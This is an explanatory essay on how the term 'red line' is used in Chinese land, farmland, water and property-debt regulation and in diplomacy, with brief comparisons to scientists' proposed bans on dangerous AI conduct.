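# "Red lines" in Chinese administration and in proposals to ban dangerous AI

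## What "red line" means in Chinese and in English

A red line, in Chinese 红线 (*hóngxiàn*), is a limit that someone declares nobody may cross. The character 红 means "red" and 线 means "line". Chinese planners use the phrase for boundaries on maps, and Chinese ministries use it for national quotas. Diplomats from many countries use it to warn an adversary. More recently, scientists have used it for things that no artificial intelligence (AI) system should ever do.

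A literal translation of "red line" can give the reader the wrong idea of the limit. China's trial *Notice on Strengthening the Management of Ecological Protection Red Lines*, issued by the natural resources ministry and two other bodies, forbids development inside the red line around a protected forest, but outside the core zones of nature reserves it permits research, modest tourism and grazing by existing residents. Scientists who propose a red line for AI usually mean a flat ban. An English reader who knows only that meaning will think the herders are breaking the law, and a Chinese planner used to managed boundaries might reasonably ask which office approves exceptions to an AI ban.

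### From the edge of a road to a national quota

Wang Xiangrong, an environmental scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces 红线 to urban planning, where it generally referred to the boundary of a piece of land. Wang writes in *Strategic Comments and Suggestions on the Red-line State Policy of Ecological Protection* that officials later extended the word from limits on space to limits on quantity and quality.

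Planners still use "red line" in the older way. The Ministry of Construction's *城市规划基本术语标准* (1998), a national glossary of planning terms, has entries for the "road red line" (道路红线) and the "building red line" (建筑红线). In its explanatory notes, the ministry requires a detailed plan to state how far back from the red line buildings must stand. The plan must also fix the red-line position of every branch road and give the control points' coordinates and elevations, which a surveyor could use to mark the line on the ground.

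Beijing's planners have written down when their road lines may move. In its *Code for Planning Design of Segment Widening and Corner Cutting of Road Boundary Line* (2020), the city's planning commission defines the road red line as the division between road land and other land. (The official English version drops the colour altogether and has "road boundary line".) For district-level plans the rule turns on how dense the street network is:

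- At 10 kilometres of road or more per square kilometre, planners may not widen the red line at a junction.
- Between 8 and 10 kilometres, they may widen it only at junctions along trunk roads.
- Below 8 kilometres, they must widen it, by 5 metres on each side for a trunk road less than 50 metres across.

In existing districts where the land around a junction is not being redeveloped, the red line stays where it is. If a junction falls outside these rules but needs more room, experts review the case and settle a design. When Beijing widens a junction, it moves the red line as its own code provides, and nobody would call that crossing a red line.

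According to Dialogue Earth's *China's 'ecological red lines' unlikely to protect*, the term reached a wider public in March 2007, when Premier Wen Jiabao told the National People's Congress that China would hold to a red line of 1.8 billion mu of farmland (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare). The figure specifies how much farmland the country must keep, but not where. By the mid-2010s Wang could list nine national red lines for resources and the environment, which take different forms. One is a ceiling of 700 billion cubic metres of water use a year by 2030, and another is a floor of 800 million mu of wetland. The one for carbon is a cut of 40 to 45 per cent in emissions per unit of GDP between 2005 and 2020, which most English speakers would call a target.

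Numbers of this kind can change too. In 2016 nine ministries told local governments to set caps on energy, water and industrial land, subject to approval by the State Council, China's cabinet. The caps could be revised, but only in exceptional cases, the South China Morning Post reported in *China sets regional 'red lines' to cut coal, water and energy use*.

Some Chinese red lines are not negotiable. Zou Changxin, then deputy head of an institute under the environment ministry, told Dialogue Earth that some red lines are quantitative and others qualitative. A developer may build on reserved farmland if someone makes up the loss elsewhere, but nobody can make up the loss of an extinct species. Zou said the environment ministry's own lines were of this stricter kind, allowing no reduction in area and no weakening of the land's ecological function. Chinese administration therefore uses the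 same term for both managed limits and absolute ones.

Officials did not agree on that word either. When the same reporters asked whether the ministry's red line was the same as Xi Jinping's, Zou answered "not entirely". Wang complains that the forestry, water, marine and environment authorities had each designated their own red lines, and counts at least six competing names for the environmental ones. Wang thinks the term spread anyway because the Party leadership borrowed it to show how serious it was about protecting the environment. On that account, 红线 was used rhetorically as well as technically from early on. Wang closes by insisting that the ecological line is a solid line and not a dotted one, which suggests that not everyone was treating it as solid.

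Chinese officials may reserve the word "red" for lines that protect something. Chinese land-use plans rest on three control lines, which the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office, in *三区三线* (2023), translates into English as a red line for farmland, a red line for ecological conservation and a "boundary line" for urban development. The Chinese terms differ in the same way, even though all three lines constrain builders.

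### 底线, the bottom line

Chinese policy writing often pairs 红线 with a second word, 底线 (*dǐxiàn*), literally "bottom line". It means the minimum that an authority must preserve.

The modern sense of 底线 may well come from English. In a language column for China Daily, *Bottom line译为"底线"吗?*, Zhu Yuqing (2007) explained that the word originally had only two meanings: the end line of a ball court, and an informer planted among one's opponents. By the 2000s journalists were using it in other ways. One wrote that a city's 底线 for treating patients with SARS, the respiratory disease, was 6,000 people, and the one-China principle was described as "our 底线". Zhu could not find these senses in the standard dictionary of modern Chinese and concluded that writers had probably adapted them from "bottom line". Absence from a dictionary is modest evidence, so "probably" seems right. The Chinese word did not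 take on the English phrase's financial meaning, the last line of a company's accounts.

A 底线 suggests a floor below which conditions must not fall, and a 红线 suggests a line at which one has to stop. *关于加快推进生态文明建设的意见* (2015), the joint opinions of the Party Central Committee and the State Council on "ecological civilization", distinguishes the two only briefly. It calls for an upper limit (上限) on resource use, a 底线 for environmental quality and a 红线 for ecological protection, but the heading over all three is "red lines". A few sentences later, it makes the rule that air, water and soil may only get better, which is the substance of the environmental 底线, a "responsibility red line" for local governments. The same passage also lists "three red lines" for water, one of which limits how much water the country may draw.

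Other writers also blur the distinction between "red line" and "bottom line" (底线). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Three-dimensional frame exploration of the ecological protection red line in China*, describe the ecological red line as a minimum guarantee line, which is nearly a definition of 底线. The environment ministry's technical guidelines, as Wang quotes them, describe the red line as a strictly controlled boundary and "also the bottom line" of ecological security.

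Perhaps the most workable distinction is that 底线 refers to an end, something that must survive, while 红线 refers to a means, the control officials impose to protect it. Dai Yande (2016), then deputy director of the state planning commission's energy institute, comes close to this when he pairs "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) with "red-line awareness" (红线意识) and writes that red-line controls on resources are a means and not an end. He adds that controlling energy use does not mean stopping its growth or imposing one rule on every region, which is very different in tone from "red line" in an English headline.

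### The warning to an adversary

The English phrase also has a history involving a map. On 31 July 1928, the oil companies now known as BP, Shell, Total and ExxonMobil settled their shares in the Turkish Petroleum Company, a joint venture. According to GEO ExPro, they would collaborate through it in the Middle East instead of fighting each other for the region's oil. The partners accepted a "self-denying" clause that barred each of them from seeking oil in the region on its own. At one of the meetings, someone drew a red line on a map around the former Ottoman Empire to show where the clause applied, and according to Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 10 Overview*, the clause became known as the Red Line Agreement.

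Popular histories often derive the political phrase from that map, but the link is hard to prove. Dictionary.com dates the noun only to 1960–65, and Hebrew is another possible source. Israeli politicians have favoured the metaphor since at least 1975, when Foreign Minister Yigal Allon said Washington had drawn a red line that Arab countries knew they must not cross. The linguist Ben Zimmer pointed out on Visual Thesaurus that Israelis also use the Hebrew equivalent, *kav adom*, for a critical water level in Lake Kinneret, the Sea of Galilee, so using "red line" for a measured limit is not unique to Chinese.

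In present-day English, "red line" is mostly used in confrontations. Dictionary.com gives two relevant definitions: a limit one cannot pass without bad consequences, and a point beyond which a person or group will not negotiate. Both assume another party who might cross the line or press for more concessions.

President Barack Obama gave the best-known example on 20 August 2012. He said that if the Syrian government began moving or using large amounts of chemical weapons, that would cross a red line and "change my calculus". He did not say how he would respond. Reports of chemical attacks followed, and by May 2013 Senator John McCain was saying that the line "was apparently written in disappearing ink" (Smith 2013, *Word in the News*). That August a far larger chemical attack struck Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened to strike Syria but did not do so that year.

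Obama defended himself by saying "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line", by which he meant the treaty that forbids chemical weapons. Within about a year, he had used the phrase for both a warning and a treaty ban. A warning loses its force when the state that gave it fails to act, but a treaty ban remains the rule whether or not Washington enforces it.

Chinese leaders use 红线 as a warning in just this way. *Political 'red lines'* (DW, 2024) lists Xi's refusal to accept a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan alongside ultimatums from Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and the European Union's foreign affairs chief, Josep Borrell. But "red line" in an English translation does not prove that the Chinese speaker said 红线. HKU's *red line 底線*, a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters, includes two reports of Foreign Minister Wang Yi's May 2020 warning to the United States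 over Taiwan, and a Hong Kong broadcaster used 底线 where Time magazine used "red line".

The clearest case is from 16 November 2024, when Xi met Biden in Lima. Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024) lists the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), traces these red lines to the two men's 2022 meeting in Bali. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the list as an attempt to set terms for Donald Trump's second administration.

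Xi listed subjects rather than specific acts. An American official cannot tell from "democracy and human rights" which speech or sanction would go too far, and such a line cannot be marked out on the ground. That may be an advantage in a warning, because the side giving it can decide afterwards what counted as crossing the line.

At the same meeting, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many people who work on AI safety would call that a red line, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the phrase in its overview only for China's four demands.

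### Four senses

The meaning of "red line" depends on how the phrase is used, and only loosely on the country. Chinese officials use it to issue warnings, as Americans do. Israelis have a red line for the level of a lake, and Western oil companies once drew one on a map. The phrase has four senses that need separate names.

| Sense | Who sets it | What counts as crossing it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
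| Mapped boundary | A public authority with power over the land | Doing something inside or beyond the line that the rules do not allow | The road red line in a Beijing district plan |
| Binding number | A government or ministry | Letting a total rise above its maximum or fall below its minimum | 1.8 billion mu of farmland |
| Warning to another state | The government that gives the warning | Whatever that government decides to treat as a crossing | Obama on Syria; Xi's four red lines |
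| Ban on AI conduct | So far, mostly scientists and others who propose it | An AI system, or the person using it, does the forbidden thing | The red lines in a 2024 statement by scientists meeting in Beijing |

A mapped boundary or binding number is an *administrative red line* when a Chinese authority sets and manages it. An *AI red line* is a ban on some behaviour of AI systems. It resembles a diplomatic warning in tone but addresses different parties. Xi's four red lines restrain the United States, whereas an AI red line would restrain the laboratories of every country that accepted it, including the proposers' own.

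Chinese and Western scientists have jointly developed several such proposals through Track II dialogue, talks between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of Chinese, Western and other scientists held since 2023, produced the Beijing statement. Because the participants speak only for themselves, there is at first no authority to enforce a red line they agree on and no office to grant exceptions.

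## How an ecological protection red line is drawn, applied and changed

China's ecological protection red line (生态保护红线) is a boundary on a map, and the state strictly restricts development inside it. *More red lines drawn to protect environment* (Li, 2023) accurately describes "spatial boundaries" that enclose around 30 per cent of the country. People often mistakenly describe the red line as a number, because news reports lead with the total area and the older farmland red line is a quantity. A farmer who wants to put up a barn needs to know which side of the boundary it will stand on, and the total area doesn't show that.

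The Party and State Council's opinions on building a "Beautiful China", printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2024), require the country to keep at least 3.15 million square kilometres inside the line. *从三组卫星遥感图看生态保护成效*, a People's Daily report (Chang, 2026), gives the mapped total as about 3.19 million, of which 3.04 million is land and 0.15 million is sea. The mapped area could therefore shrink by roughly 40,000 square kilometres before it fell below the national minimum. But a single factory built in a protected mangrove swamp would break the rules, even though its area would be tiny compared with either figure.

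### From a county experiment to a national code

Friends of the Earth's *Red Lines for a Green Future* (2024) dates the first proposal for an ecological red line to 2000 and places the first trial in Anji, a county in Zhejiang province. Anji adopted a "red line control zone" in 2002, and a company inside it received compensation to move out. The State Council first mentioned the idea in national policy in 2011, and officials began trial mapping in 2012. A national assessment between 2012 and 2014 found the country's ecosystems in poor condition and concluded that adding protected areas had not been enough to reverse the decline. Legislators wrote the red line into the revised Environmental Protection Law in 2014.

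The line had little real influence on policy until 2015, when Chen Jining took over the environment ministry, according to Liu's *Ecological red lines*. In February 2017 the Party Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the *Several Opinions on Delineating and Strictly Observing the Ecological Protection Red Lines*, which included a timetable. Provinces around Beijing and along the Yangtze were to set their lines by the end of that year, and the others by the end of 2018. The whole map was due in 2020, with a decade after that to improve the layout, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

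The central government approved 15 provincial plans in 2018. Officials then spent several years reviewing the plans and settling conflicts, and finished the national map in 2022, two years late.

The legal basis changed again in 2026. The National People's Congress adopted the Ecological and Environmental Code on 12 March, and it came into force on 15 August. It has 1,242 articles and replaces ten laws, among them the Environmental Protection Law, as Fujian's finance department explained in a bulletin for its staff. Four articles matter most for the red line:

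- Under Article 59, planners draw the line in territorial spatial plans, together with farmland and the boundary for urban growth.
- Article 60 gives priority to areas of extreme ecological importance or fragility. Anyone who exploits natural resources or builds must observe the line and do no environmental damage, and provincial governments must supervise human activity inside it and regularly assess how well protection is working.
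- Article 67 carries the line into local zoning schemes. Each zone has a list of conditions for new projects, and the Code bans production or construction that breaches the list.
- Article 113 provides compensation for places and people that protect red-line areas, and more central funding for regions where the line covers a larger share of the land.

The adopted wording of Article 113 appears in the copy of the Code posted by 福建省发改委, Fujian's planning commission. The wording above for the other three articles comes from the draft put to the Congress on 5 March. Legislators made more than 260 changes to the draft in the following days, but their report on the main amendments lists none to these articles. The People's Daily also repeated the opening of Article 60 almost word for word in April.

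Article 60 lists no exceptions. The trial notice that three national bodies issued in 2022, and the local rules under it, still set out what a herder or a railway company may do inside the line.

### Who draws the line, and around what

Under the 2017 scheme, the environment ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, first decided which kinds of wetland, forest, grassland and other ecosystems needed protection and coordinated lines that crossed provincial borders, according to UNEP's summary of the *Guidelines on delimitation of ecological protection red line*. Each province then mapped its own territory and sent the result to the State Council. After the State Council approved the line, the provincial government published it and became responsible for it.

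Surveyors followed existing boundaries, which UNEP lists as forest lines, snow lines, watersheds, the shores of lakes and reservoirs, and the borders of nature reserves. The guidelines also call for standard signs to show where the red line runs.

Xie Haixia, who heads the natural resources ministry's spatial planning bureau, told the People's Daily that planners had put inside the red line every area that was extremely important for functions such as storing water or sustaining biodiversity. They also included land extremely prone to erosion or desertification, and rarer features such as mangroves, coral reefs, seagrass beds and glaciers. Older nature reserves had often followed political or cultural divisions, so some overlapped while others left gaps. Hou (2025), in *A red line that ensures development while protecting biological diversity*, credits the red line with connecting previously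 isolated reserves, which makes it easier for animals to move as the climate changes.

### What the rules forbid and what they permit

The strictest rules apply in the core zones of nature reserves and parks, where the authorities in principle forbid all human activity. In Hainan's tropical rainforest, 459 households left the core area to make room for the Hainan gibbon, one of the world's rarest apes. Fu Zhiming, who leads the resettled village, told Chang that families had lived in those mountains for generations and did not want to go. "But the red line [红线] is the bottom line [底线]," he added. There are now 44 gibbons. The villagers' average income has risen from about 2,000 yuan a year to more than 20,000, helped by new rubber groves and mushroom farming.

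Elsewhere inside the line, the authorities forbid construction for development or production but permit "limited human activities" that do not damage ecological functions. Shanghai's rules of April 2025, which apply the national notice to the city, list nine kinds:

1. Patrols, research, surveying, environmental monitoring, disaster relief, military activity and epidemic control, with the facilities they need.
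2. Farming, grazing, fishing and fish farming by existing residents and other lawful rights holders, provided they do not expand their land or graze it more heavily.
3. Approved archaeology, fossil digs, specimen collection and heritage conservation.
4. Forest tending and replanting under a management plan.
5. Moderate tourism and public education, with supporting facilities such as footpaths, car parks and cable cars.
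6. Roads, railways, pipelines, power lines and flood defences that are necessary and cannot avoid the zone, along with dredging and the upkeep of existing works.
7. Geological surveys and some mining, including uranium and existing oil and gas fields.
8. Ecological restoration under an official plan.
9. Other activities that laws and regulations allow.

Nobody may reclaim new land from the sea, or enclose it, for any of these.

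Friends of the Earth explains the Chinese term to its readers as "an insurmountable boundary, a border which can never be crossed". That describes the core zones fairly well but the rest of the red line area poorly, because companies with a permit may mine uranium there.

### A water main that cannot go round

Suppose that a Shanghai utility wants to lay a water main across red-line land outside any core zone. The project must be necessary, must have no route that avoids the zone, and must fit a spatial plan at district level or above. If the main needs new construction land, approval runs as follows:

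1. The district government, or the city department in charge of water, prepares a report arguing that the project qualifies, and experts review it.
2. The district or department sends the report to the city's planning and natural resources bureau with its own preliminary opinion.
3. The bureau examines the case and consults the city's environment, agriculture and forestry authorities.
4. If the project meets the requirements, the bureau asks the municipal government for its consent.
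5. The bureau issues a written finding that the main counts as a permitted limited human activity.

Smaller projects have simpler procedures. A utility that is only repairing an existing pipe, and needs a planning permit but no new land, applies to the district planning office, which decides with the district government's consent. Surveyors who build nothing only have to notify the district environment office. If the city accepted the argument for a route when it approved the water plan, the utility doesn't have to justify it again unless the project changes.

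The boundary stays the same throughout this procedure, and the city still decides whether the main counts as a permitted activity.

### A port on new land

Suppose a port needs land reclaimed from the sea at a site inside the marine part of the red line. The list of permitted activities bans new reclamation, so the port can go ahead only as a national major project.

Beijing's trial rules, which follow the same national notice, set out six ways to qualify:

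- The Party leadership or the State Council has named the project in a document or an approved plan, or the State Council has approved it directly.
- The Central Military Commission or its departments have approved it as a defence project.
- It is a transport or water project in a national plan.
- It is a power grid, pipeline, hydropower, nuclear or energy-mining project in a national plan.
- The State Council's investment authority has confirmed it as infrastructure that carries out a major central decision.
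- The NDRC has confirmed that it needs central help to obtain land and truly cannot avoid the zone.

A container port in a national transport plan would probably qualify, and a marina that only the city wanted would not.

Under Shanghai's rules, the port then goes through three stages. The developer first applies to the city's ocean bureau, which reviews the case for a preliminary examination of the proposed sea use. At the formal application, the ocean bureau gives an opinion on whether the port can avoid the red line, while it and the planning bureau draft a new course for the line. The municipal government then checks the papers, issues its own finding that the port cannot avoid the zone, and sends the redrawn line and the sea-use application to the State Council, whose approval moves the line.

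A national railway across red-line land also needs the State Council's approval, but Shanghai's procedure for land projects does not include redrawing the line. Reclamation may be treated differently because it leaves no sea to protect, whereas a wetland with a railway through it is still partly a wetland.

### When the line itself moves

Under the 2017 opinions, the area inside the line could grow but not shrink, except for major national infrastructure and projects for people's livelihoods, again with State Council approval. Zou Changxin had earlier ruled out any reduction, but the current rules are looser than that.

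The oil and gas rules show how much looser the restrictions are. A company that already holds an exploration right may keep exploring inside the line, but it may not enlarge its block. If it finds oil or gas worth extracting and proves the reserves, the authorities may remove the surface or sea area it needs from the red line. Shanghai and Beijing have this clause in nearly identical words, though neither is known for oilfields, so it almost certainly comes from the national notice.

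In such a case, people have learned more about the rock underneath, but the forest or seabed above is as important as it was before the discovery. Neither city's rules require anyone to add an equal area elsewhere, although China uses this kind of offset for farmland. The national minimum of 3.15 million square kilometres limits the total area that can be removed, but it does not protect any particular place.

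The authorities treat other minerals differently. Uranium miners may work inside the line, and so may miners of lithium, copper, cobalt and several other strategic minerals if the national interest requires it. The rules don't provide for moving the boundary in those cases.

Planners may also adjust the line for ecological reasons. Beijing's list of these reasons includes new assessments of ecological importance, monitoring of how much use the land can bear, and changes to the borders of nature reserves. The city must follow the national procedure and get approval before it updates the single digital map that all its planning offices use.

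Shanghai's district governments must write exit plans for buildings and businesses that were there before the line was drawn and do not fit the rules. The plans must cover timing, compensation and restoration of the land. Owners of scattered hydropower, wind and solar plants may keep running them until the project's term ends, but may not expand them. They must repair the site after the term ends.

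### Watching the line and punishing breaches

The red line encloses a third of the country, and its boundary is too long for rangers to patrol on foot, so the natural resources ministry relies on satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. The ministry's surveying institute says it detects changes in human activity inside the line as they happen. In the Qinghai section of the planned Qilian Mountains national park, staff have installed more than 1,700 devices and 520 kilometres of optical cable. They also track five snow leopards and ten Chinese mountain cats by satellite. In Shandong, researchers have built a system that identifies suspicious changes in land use from images.

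Officials mostly deal with breaches under laws that also apply outside the red line. In Shanghai, they punish illegal use of land, sea or forest under the relevant statute, pass suspected crimes to the courts and prosecutors, and pursue compensation for environmental damage. Beijing also calls for heavier penalties, within the range the law allows, for illegal land use after the line took effect. According to the official explanation to legislators, the Code fills one gap in the law by setting specific penalties for anyone who builds or produces in breach of a zone's access list.

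The 2017 opinions also made local Party committees and governments responsible for the line. The Code provides for environmental targets in officials' assessments, inspections, and an audit of natural resources when a leading official leaves a post. A county chief who allows a quarry in a protected forest could, in principle, be questioned about it after moving to another job.

### What has changed on the ground

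The measured results come from the government. Chang cites the official *China Ecological Protection Red Line Blue Book (2025)*, which compares conditions inside the line with those when planners drew it:

| Measure inside the red line | Change |
|---|---|
| Woodland | up 3,344 square kilometres |
| Water surface | up 320 square kilometres |
| Urban and rural construction land | down 6.5 square kilometres |
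| Mining land | down 5.6 square kilometres |
| Vegetation cover | up 1.29 per cent on average |
| Net primary productivity (the plant matter that vegetation adds) | up 2.22 per cent on average |

These changes are small for an area of three million square kilometres. The new woodland covers about 0.1 per cent of the land inside the line. Construction and mining land shrank only slightly, though in a country that builds as much as China, even a lack of growth would suggest that the line has some effect. The evidence is weaker because the line takes in so much high plateau and desert margin, where few developers wanted to build anyway.

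It is also hard to tell how much the red line contributed, because the government has run large restoration projects in many of the same places, and wetter or warmer years can make vegetation grow faster. A comparison with similar land just outside the line would help separate these causes, but the published figures do not include one.

The change at sea is much larger. People now use 873 square kilometres less of the marine red-line area than in 2022. That is a fall of more than 35 per cent, which implies a starting figure of a little under 2,500 square kilometres. This is probably the best sign so far that the rules have changed behaviour. But officials could also lower the figure by moving an area in use outside the line, and Chang does not say whether any did.

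Recoveries of individual species are weaker evidence. Hou calls the red line a key element in the recovery of the crested ibis, which researchers had thought extinct until they found seven birds in Shaanxi in 1981. China now has at least 5,000, but the line can hardly explain most of the increase, because conservationists began protecting the birds decades before there was a national red line.

None of these figures directly measures compliance. To assess it, one would want to know how many breaches inspectors found, how many applications they refused, and how often the State Council moved the line.

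### Which early criticisms still hold

Wang's complaint about rival ministries was well founded. Peng Yingdeng, an adviser to the environment ministry on impact assessment, told Liu in 2017 that the ministries' separate red lines had conflicted. He expected the joint opinions to end the conflicts because they came from the Party leadership and the State Council rather than a single ministry. He was largely right about the drawing of the line, since China now has one ecological red line in one set of spatial plans.

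Supervision is divided among agencies. In Beijing, the planning authority polices land use, the environment authority monitors ecological damage and the forestry authority looks after nature reserves. Mo and Zhao (2026), in *Legal System for Smart Supervision of Ecological Conservation Redline*, still criticise the mismatch between the bodies that draw the line and those that supervise it, and find that these bodies share data poorly.

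Critics also objected that nobody had defined what the red line meant in practice. The 2022 notice addressed much of this by listing permitted activities. But in a 2023 master's thesis in law, *On the Legal Issues of Ecological Protection Red-line*, Li Defeng found that the rules for different areas inside the line were vague or missing, that there was no proper mechanism for adjusting the line when conditions changed, and that the line overlapped in places with protected farmland and urban growth boundaries. Shanghai's 2025 rules fill part of the gap by specifying which office decides and which documents a developer must submit.

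The most serious criticism was that the red line was not enforced. Peng noted that county officials in Yunnan were still trying to build chemical plants away from the main rivers, and that the government had simplified the environmental checks required before construction. He warned that without proper oversight during and after construction, the environment could suffer whether or not anyone had drawn a red line. Satellite monitoring has partly addressed this problem by making new quarries hard to hide. But someone still has to act on the images, and Mo and Zhao judge the rules for holding supervisors accountable to be incomplete.

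## Red lines set as numbers for farmland, water and property debt

The farmland red line is a national total. An inspector can see whether a quarry lies inside an ecological protection zone, but finding out whether China has crossed the farmland line means counting every field in the country. A builder who paves over one field may leave the total unchanged.

### The floor under farmland

In 2007 Wen Jiabao pledged to keep 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland and promised "the strictest of land management systems", Dialogue Earth reported. Xinhua's *China adopts new law to protect farmland* (2026) still gave that figure as the red line when legislators passed the Law on Farmland Protection and Quality Improvement on 28 August 2026.

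Planners use higher figures than the one in Wen's speech. Wang gives the red line for 2020 as 1.805 billion mu. The current national spatial plan requires at least 1.865 billion mu in 2035, according to People's Daily's *珍惜每一寸土地* (2026). China could therefore miss its 2035 target by almost 65 million mu, an area about the size of Denmark, and still be above Wen's figure.

For now the country is above both. The natural resources minister, Guan Zhiou, told a press conference that it had nearly 1.94 billion mu at the end of 2024, 28 million more than in 2020 (Xinhua, 2025). That is about 75 million mu above the 2035 target. Guan's ministry reports the total and also helps to enforce the red line, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

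The new farmland law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets out how the national total is turned into local quotas. According to the text printed in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国耕地保护和质量提升法》自2027年1月1日起施行* (2026), each spatial plan must carry out the farmland target in the plan one level up, so the total passes from the centre to the provinces and down to the counties. The head of each province is primarily responsible for meeting its target. As of June 2026, every province had more farmland than its plan required.

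Each quota includes a stricter one for "permanent basic farmland", the most productive land. According to Legal Daily's *为夯实国家粮食安全根基提供法治保障* (2026), the national minimum for 2035 is 1.546 billion mu, and each province must generally put at least 80 per cent of its farmland in this class. Officials have to designate particular fields to fill the quota, so at this level the farmland red line is a boundary as well as a number. Rules issued in August 2025 let them replace worse fields with better ones.

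If a province's total falls too low, the State Council orders it to add farmland of matching quantity and quality by a deadline, and the natural resources and agriculture ministries inspect the result. Local governments that respond poorly to the national land inspectors face a harsher penalty, which could hurt a city that wants to expand more than a fine would. When inspectors' findings lead to an order to fix problems, the authorities stop accepting and approving that area's applications to convert farmland or acquire land, Sun Luping of the natural resources ministry told CCTV News (2026) in *首部耕地保护专门立法 专家解读多项“首次”*.

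The quotas can change as well. Planners who need a different farmland target must ask the authority that approved the original plan.

### Building on one field and replacing it with another

China maintains its total farmland through an offset rule called 占补平衡 (*zhànbǔ pínghéng*), roughly "balancing what is taken with what is added". Suppose a city builds an industrial park on 100 hectares of rice paddy and pays for 100 hectares of new terraces on a hillside. The farmland total stays the same, but if the terraces yield half as much grain per hectare as the paddies did, the country loses the harvest of 50 hectares of paddy.

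Chinese officials have made this complaint themselves. Shi Hong (2026), in *严守耕地保护红线 筑牢粮食安全根基*, lists replacement land that is too small and too poor among the reasons for passing the new law. Two years earlier, the Party and the State Council had told local governments to balance quantity, quality and productive capacity. Their opinions, as released by Xinhua, prohibit three ways of cheating, of which a count of hectares would reveal only the first: replacing less land than was taken, replacing good land with bad, and replacing large unbroken fields with scattered ones.

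The red line of 1.8 billion mu counts every hectare of farmland equally, whatever its type or location. *Survey reveals notable growth in farmland* (Zhao, 2024) reports that half of China's farmland in the 2023 land survey was dryland, a quarter was irrigated and slightly under a quarter was paddy. The survey also found that farmland had grown in both the north and the south, after years in which the two had diverged. During those years, gains in one half of the country could offset losses in the other, and the national total would not have shown it.

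The new law tightens the rule by bringing every kind of farmland occupation under the offset system and requiring replacement land to match the land taken in both quantity and quality, according to China Daily's *China bolsters development of farmland* (2026). A province above its quota therefore doesn't seem free to use up the surplus. Sun adds that land which fails its quality inspection cannot count as a replacement, and that the state will strictly limit the ploughing of unused salty ground, an obvious source of cheap new farmland. How much these rules help will depend on the inspectors, since local officials who need an offset have a strong incentive to find the new soil good enough.

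Normally the replacement farmland has to be in the same province. But a province that is very short of spare land, and cannot replace what a major national project has taken, may ask the State Council for permission to replace it elsewhere. If a coastal province loses 1,000 hectares to a railway hub and can replace only 600 within its borders, it might get approval to replace the other 400 in a distant province. The coastal province then has 400 hectares less farmland, but the national total is unchanged.

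Land allowances can also be worth money. In Puyuan, a town in Zhejiang province, officials consolidated scattered village housing plots and fields into large blocks of farmland. This left the town with a surplus building allowance, which went into a project shared with villages in other areas. The villages taking part earn an average of nearly a million yuan a year from it.

### Zou Changxin's distinction

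In Dialogue Earth, Zou Changxin distinguished quantitative red lines, such as the one for farmland, from qualitative ones, such as a line protecting a species. The distinction depends on whether a substitute exists. A number suits a red line when the things it counts are nearly interchangeable, so that losing one and gaining another leaves people about as well off. Grain from a new field feeds people as well as grain from the old one, but a population of another primate species can't replace a lost population of gibbons.

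Farmland fits the quantitative class less neatly than Zou's example suggests. People who complain about poor replacement land are saying that it doesn't really replace what was lost. Some soil is close to irreplaceable. The new law gives the black earth of the north-east special protection and priority for designation as permanent basic farmland, because it can't be recreated on replacement land in time to meet a deadline. So the farmland red line also has a qualitative part, which the 1.8 billion figure doesn't measure.

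Zou's distinction is also a poor guide to which rules are stricter in practice. Rules that allow trade-offs can demand more of developers than rules protecting irreplaceable things, at least when it comes to replacing land. A company that builds on an ordinary wheat field must see that someone replaces it, while Shanghai's and Beijing's rules for ecological zones let the authorities remove an area for a proven oilfield without adding any land elsewhere. People who propose numerical caps on AI face a version of Zou's question, since a cap on a total makes sense only if the units it counts are about equally dangerous.

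### Three limits on water

The ceiling of 700 billion cubic metres on yearly water use comes with two other limits, which cover water efficiency and pollution. Officials assign stretches of river or lake, called "water function zones", to purposes such as drinking supply. The pollution limit requires more than 95 per cent of these zones to meet their quality standard by 2030, according to Wang.

The first two limits are linked because total water use equals economic output multiplied by the water used per unit of output. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, it will be 48 per cent higher after ten years, so a country already at its ceiling must cut water use per unit by about a third to stay there. An efficiency limit assigns that cut to particular factories and irrigation districts, which could otherwise each assume that someone else would save the water.

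An efficiency limit alone would not cap total water use, because a region could halve the water it uses per tonne of steel and then make three times as much steel. A region could also meet the limits on efficiency and total use while pouring untreated waste into its rivers, so pollution needs its own limit.

All three can be met nationally while some places do badly. A cubic metre saved in the wet south counts in full towards the 700 billion, but it doesn't help a falling water table in the north unless a canal carries the water there. The pollution limit also allows some local failures. If there were 1,000 function zones, nearly 50 could be badly polluted and the country would still meet its target. Wang's list does include one limit that allows no such failures, a requirement that all discharges into protected marine areas meet the standard by 2020.

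Inspectors who look at individual rivers can find problems that a national percentage doesn't show. In 2021 central government inspectors singled out the Fuzhou River, near the north-eastern port of Dalian, because officials had failed to cut its nitrogen as required. Local staff needed to know which farms and outfalls were responsible, so they set up more than 200 monitoring points and traced most of the pollution to livestock manure and treated sewage. By 2025 they had brought total nitrogen down to 4.92 milligrams per litre, according to People's Daily.

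### A price for each line crossed

In August 2020 Chinese regulators introduced the "three red lines" (三条红线) for property developers, many of which had borrowed heavily to buy land and build flats. Each line is a ratio from the company's balance sheet:

1. Liabilities must not exceed 70 per cent of assets, after leaving out money that buyers have paid in advance for unfinished homes.
2. Net debt, meaning interest-bearing debt minus cash, must not exceed 100 per cent of equity, the owners' share of the company.
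3. Cash must at least equal the debt that falls due within a year.

A developer that failed one of these tests had not committed an offence. It lost some of its freedom to borrow, according to how many lines it had crossed:

| Lines crossed | Most that interest-bearing debt could grow in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15 per cent |
| One | 10 per cent |
| Two | 5 per cent |
| Three | No growth |

Each line a developer crossed therefore lowered its permitted debt growth by five percentage points. For a company that owed 70 billion yuan, that meant 3.5 billion yuan less in new loans. Only the last row resembles a ban, and even there the company could keep its existing debt.

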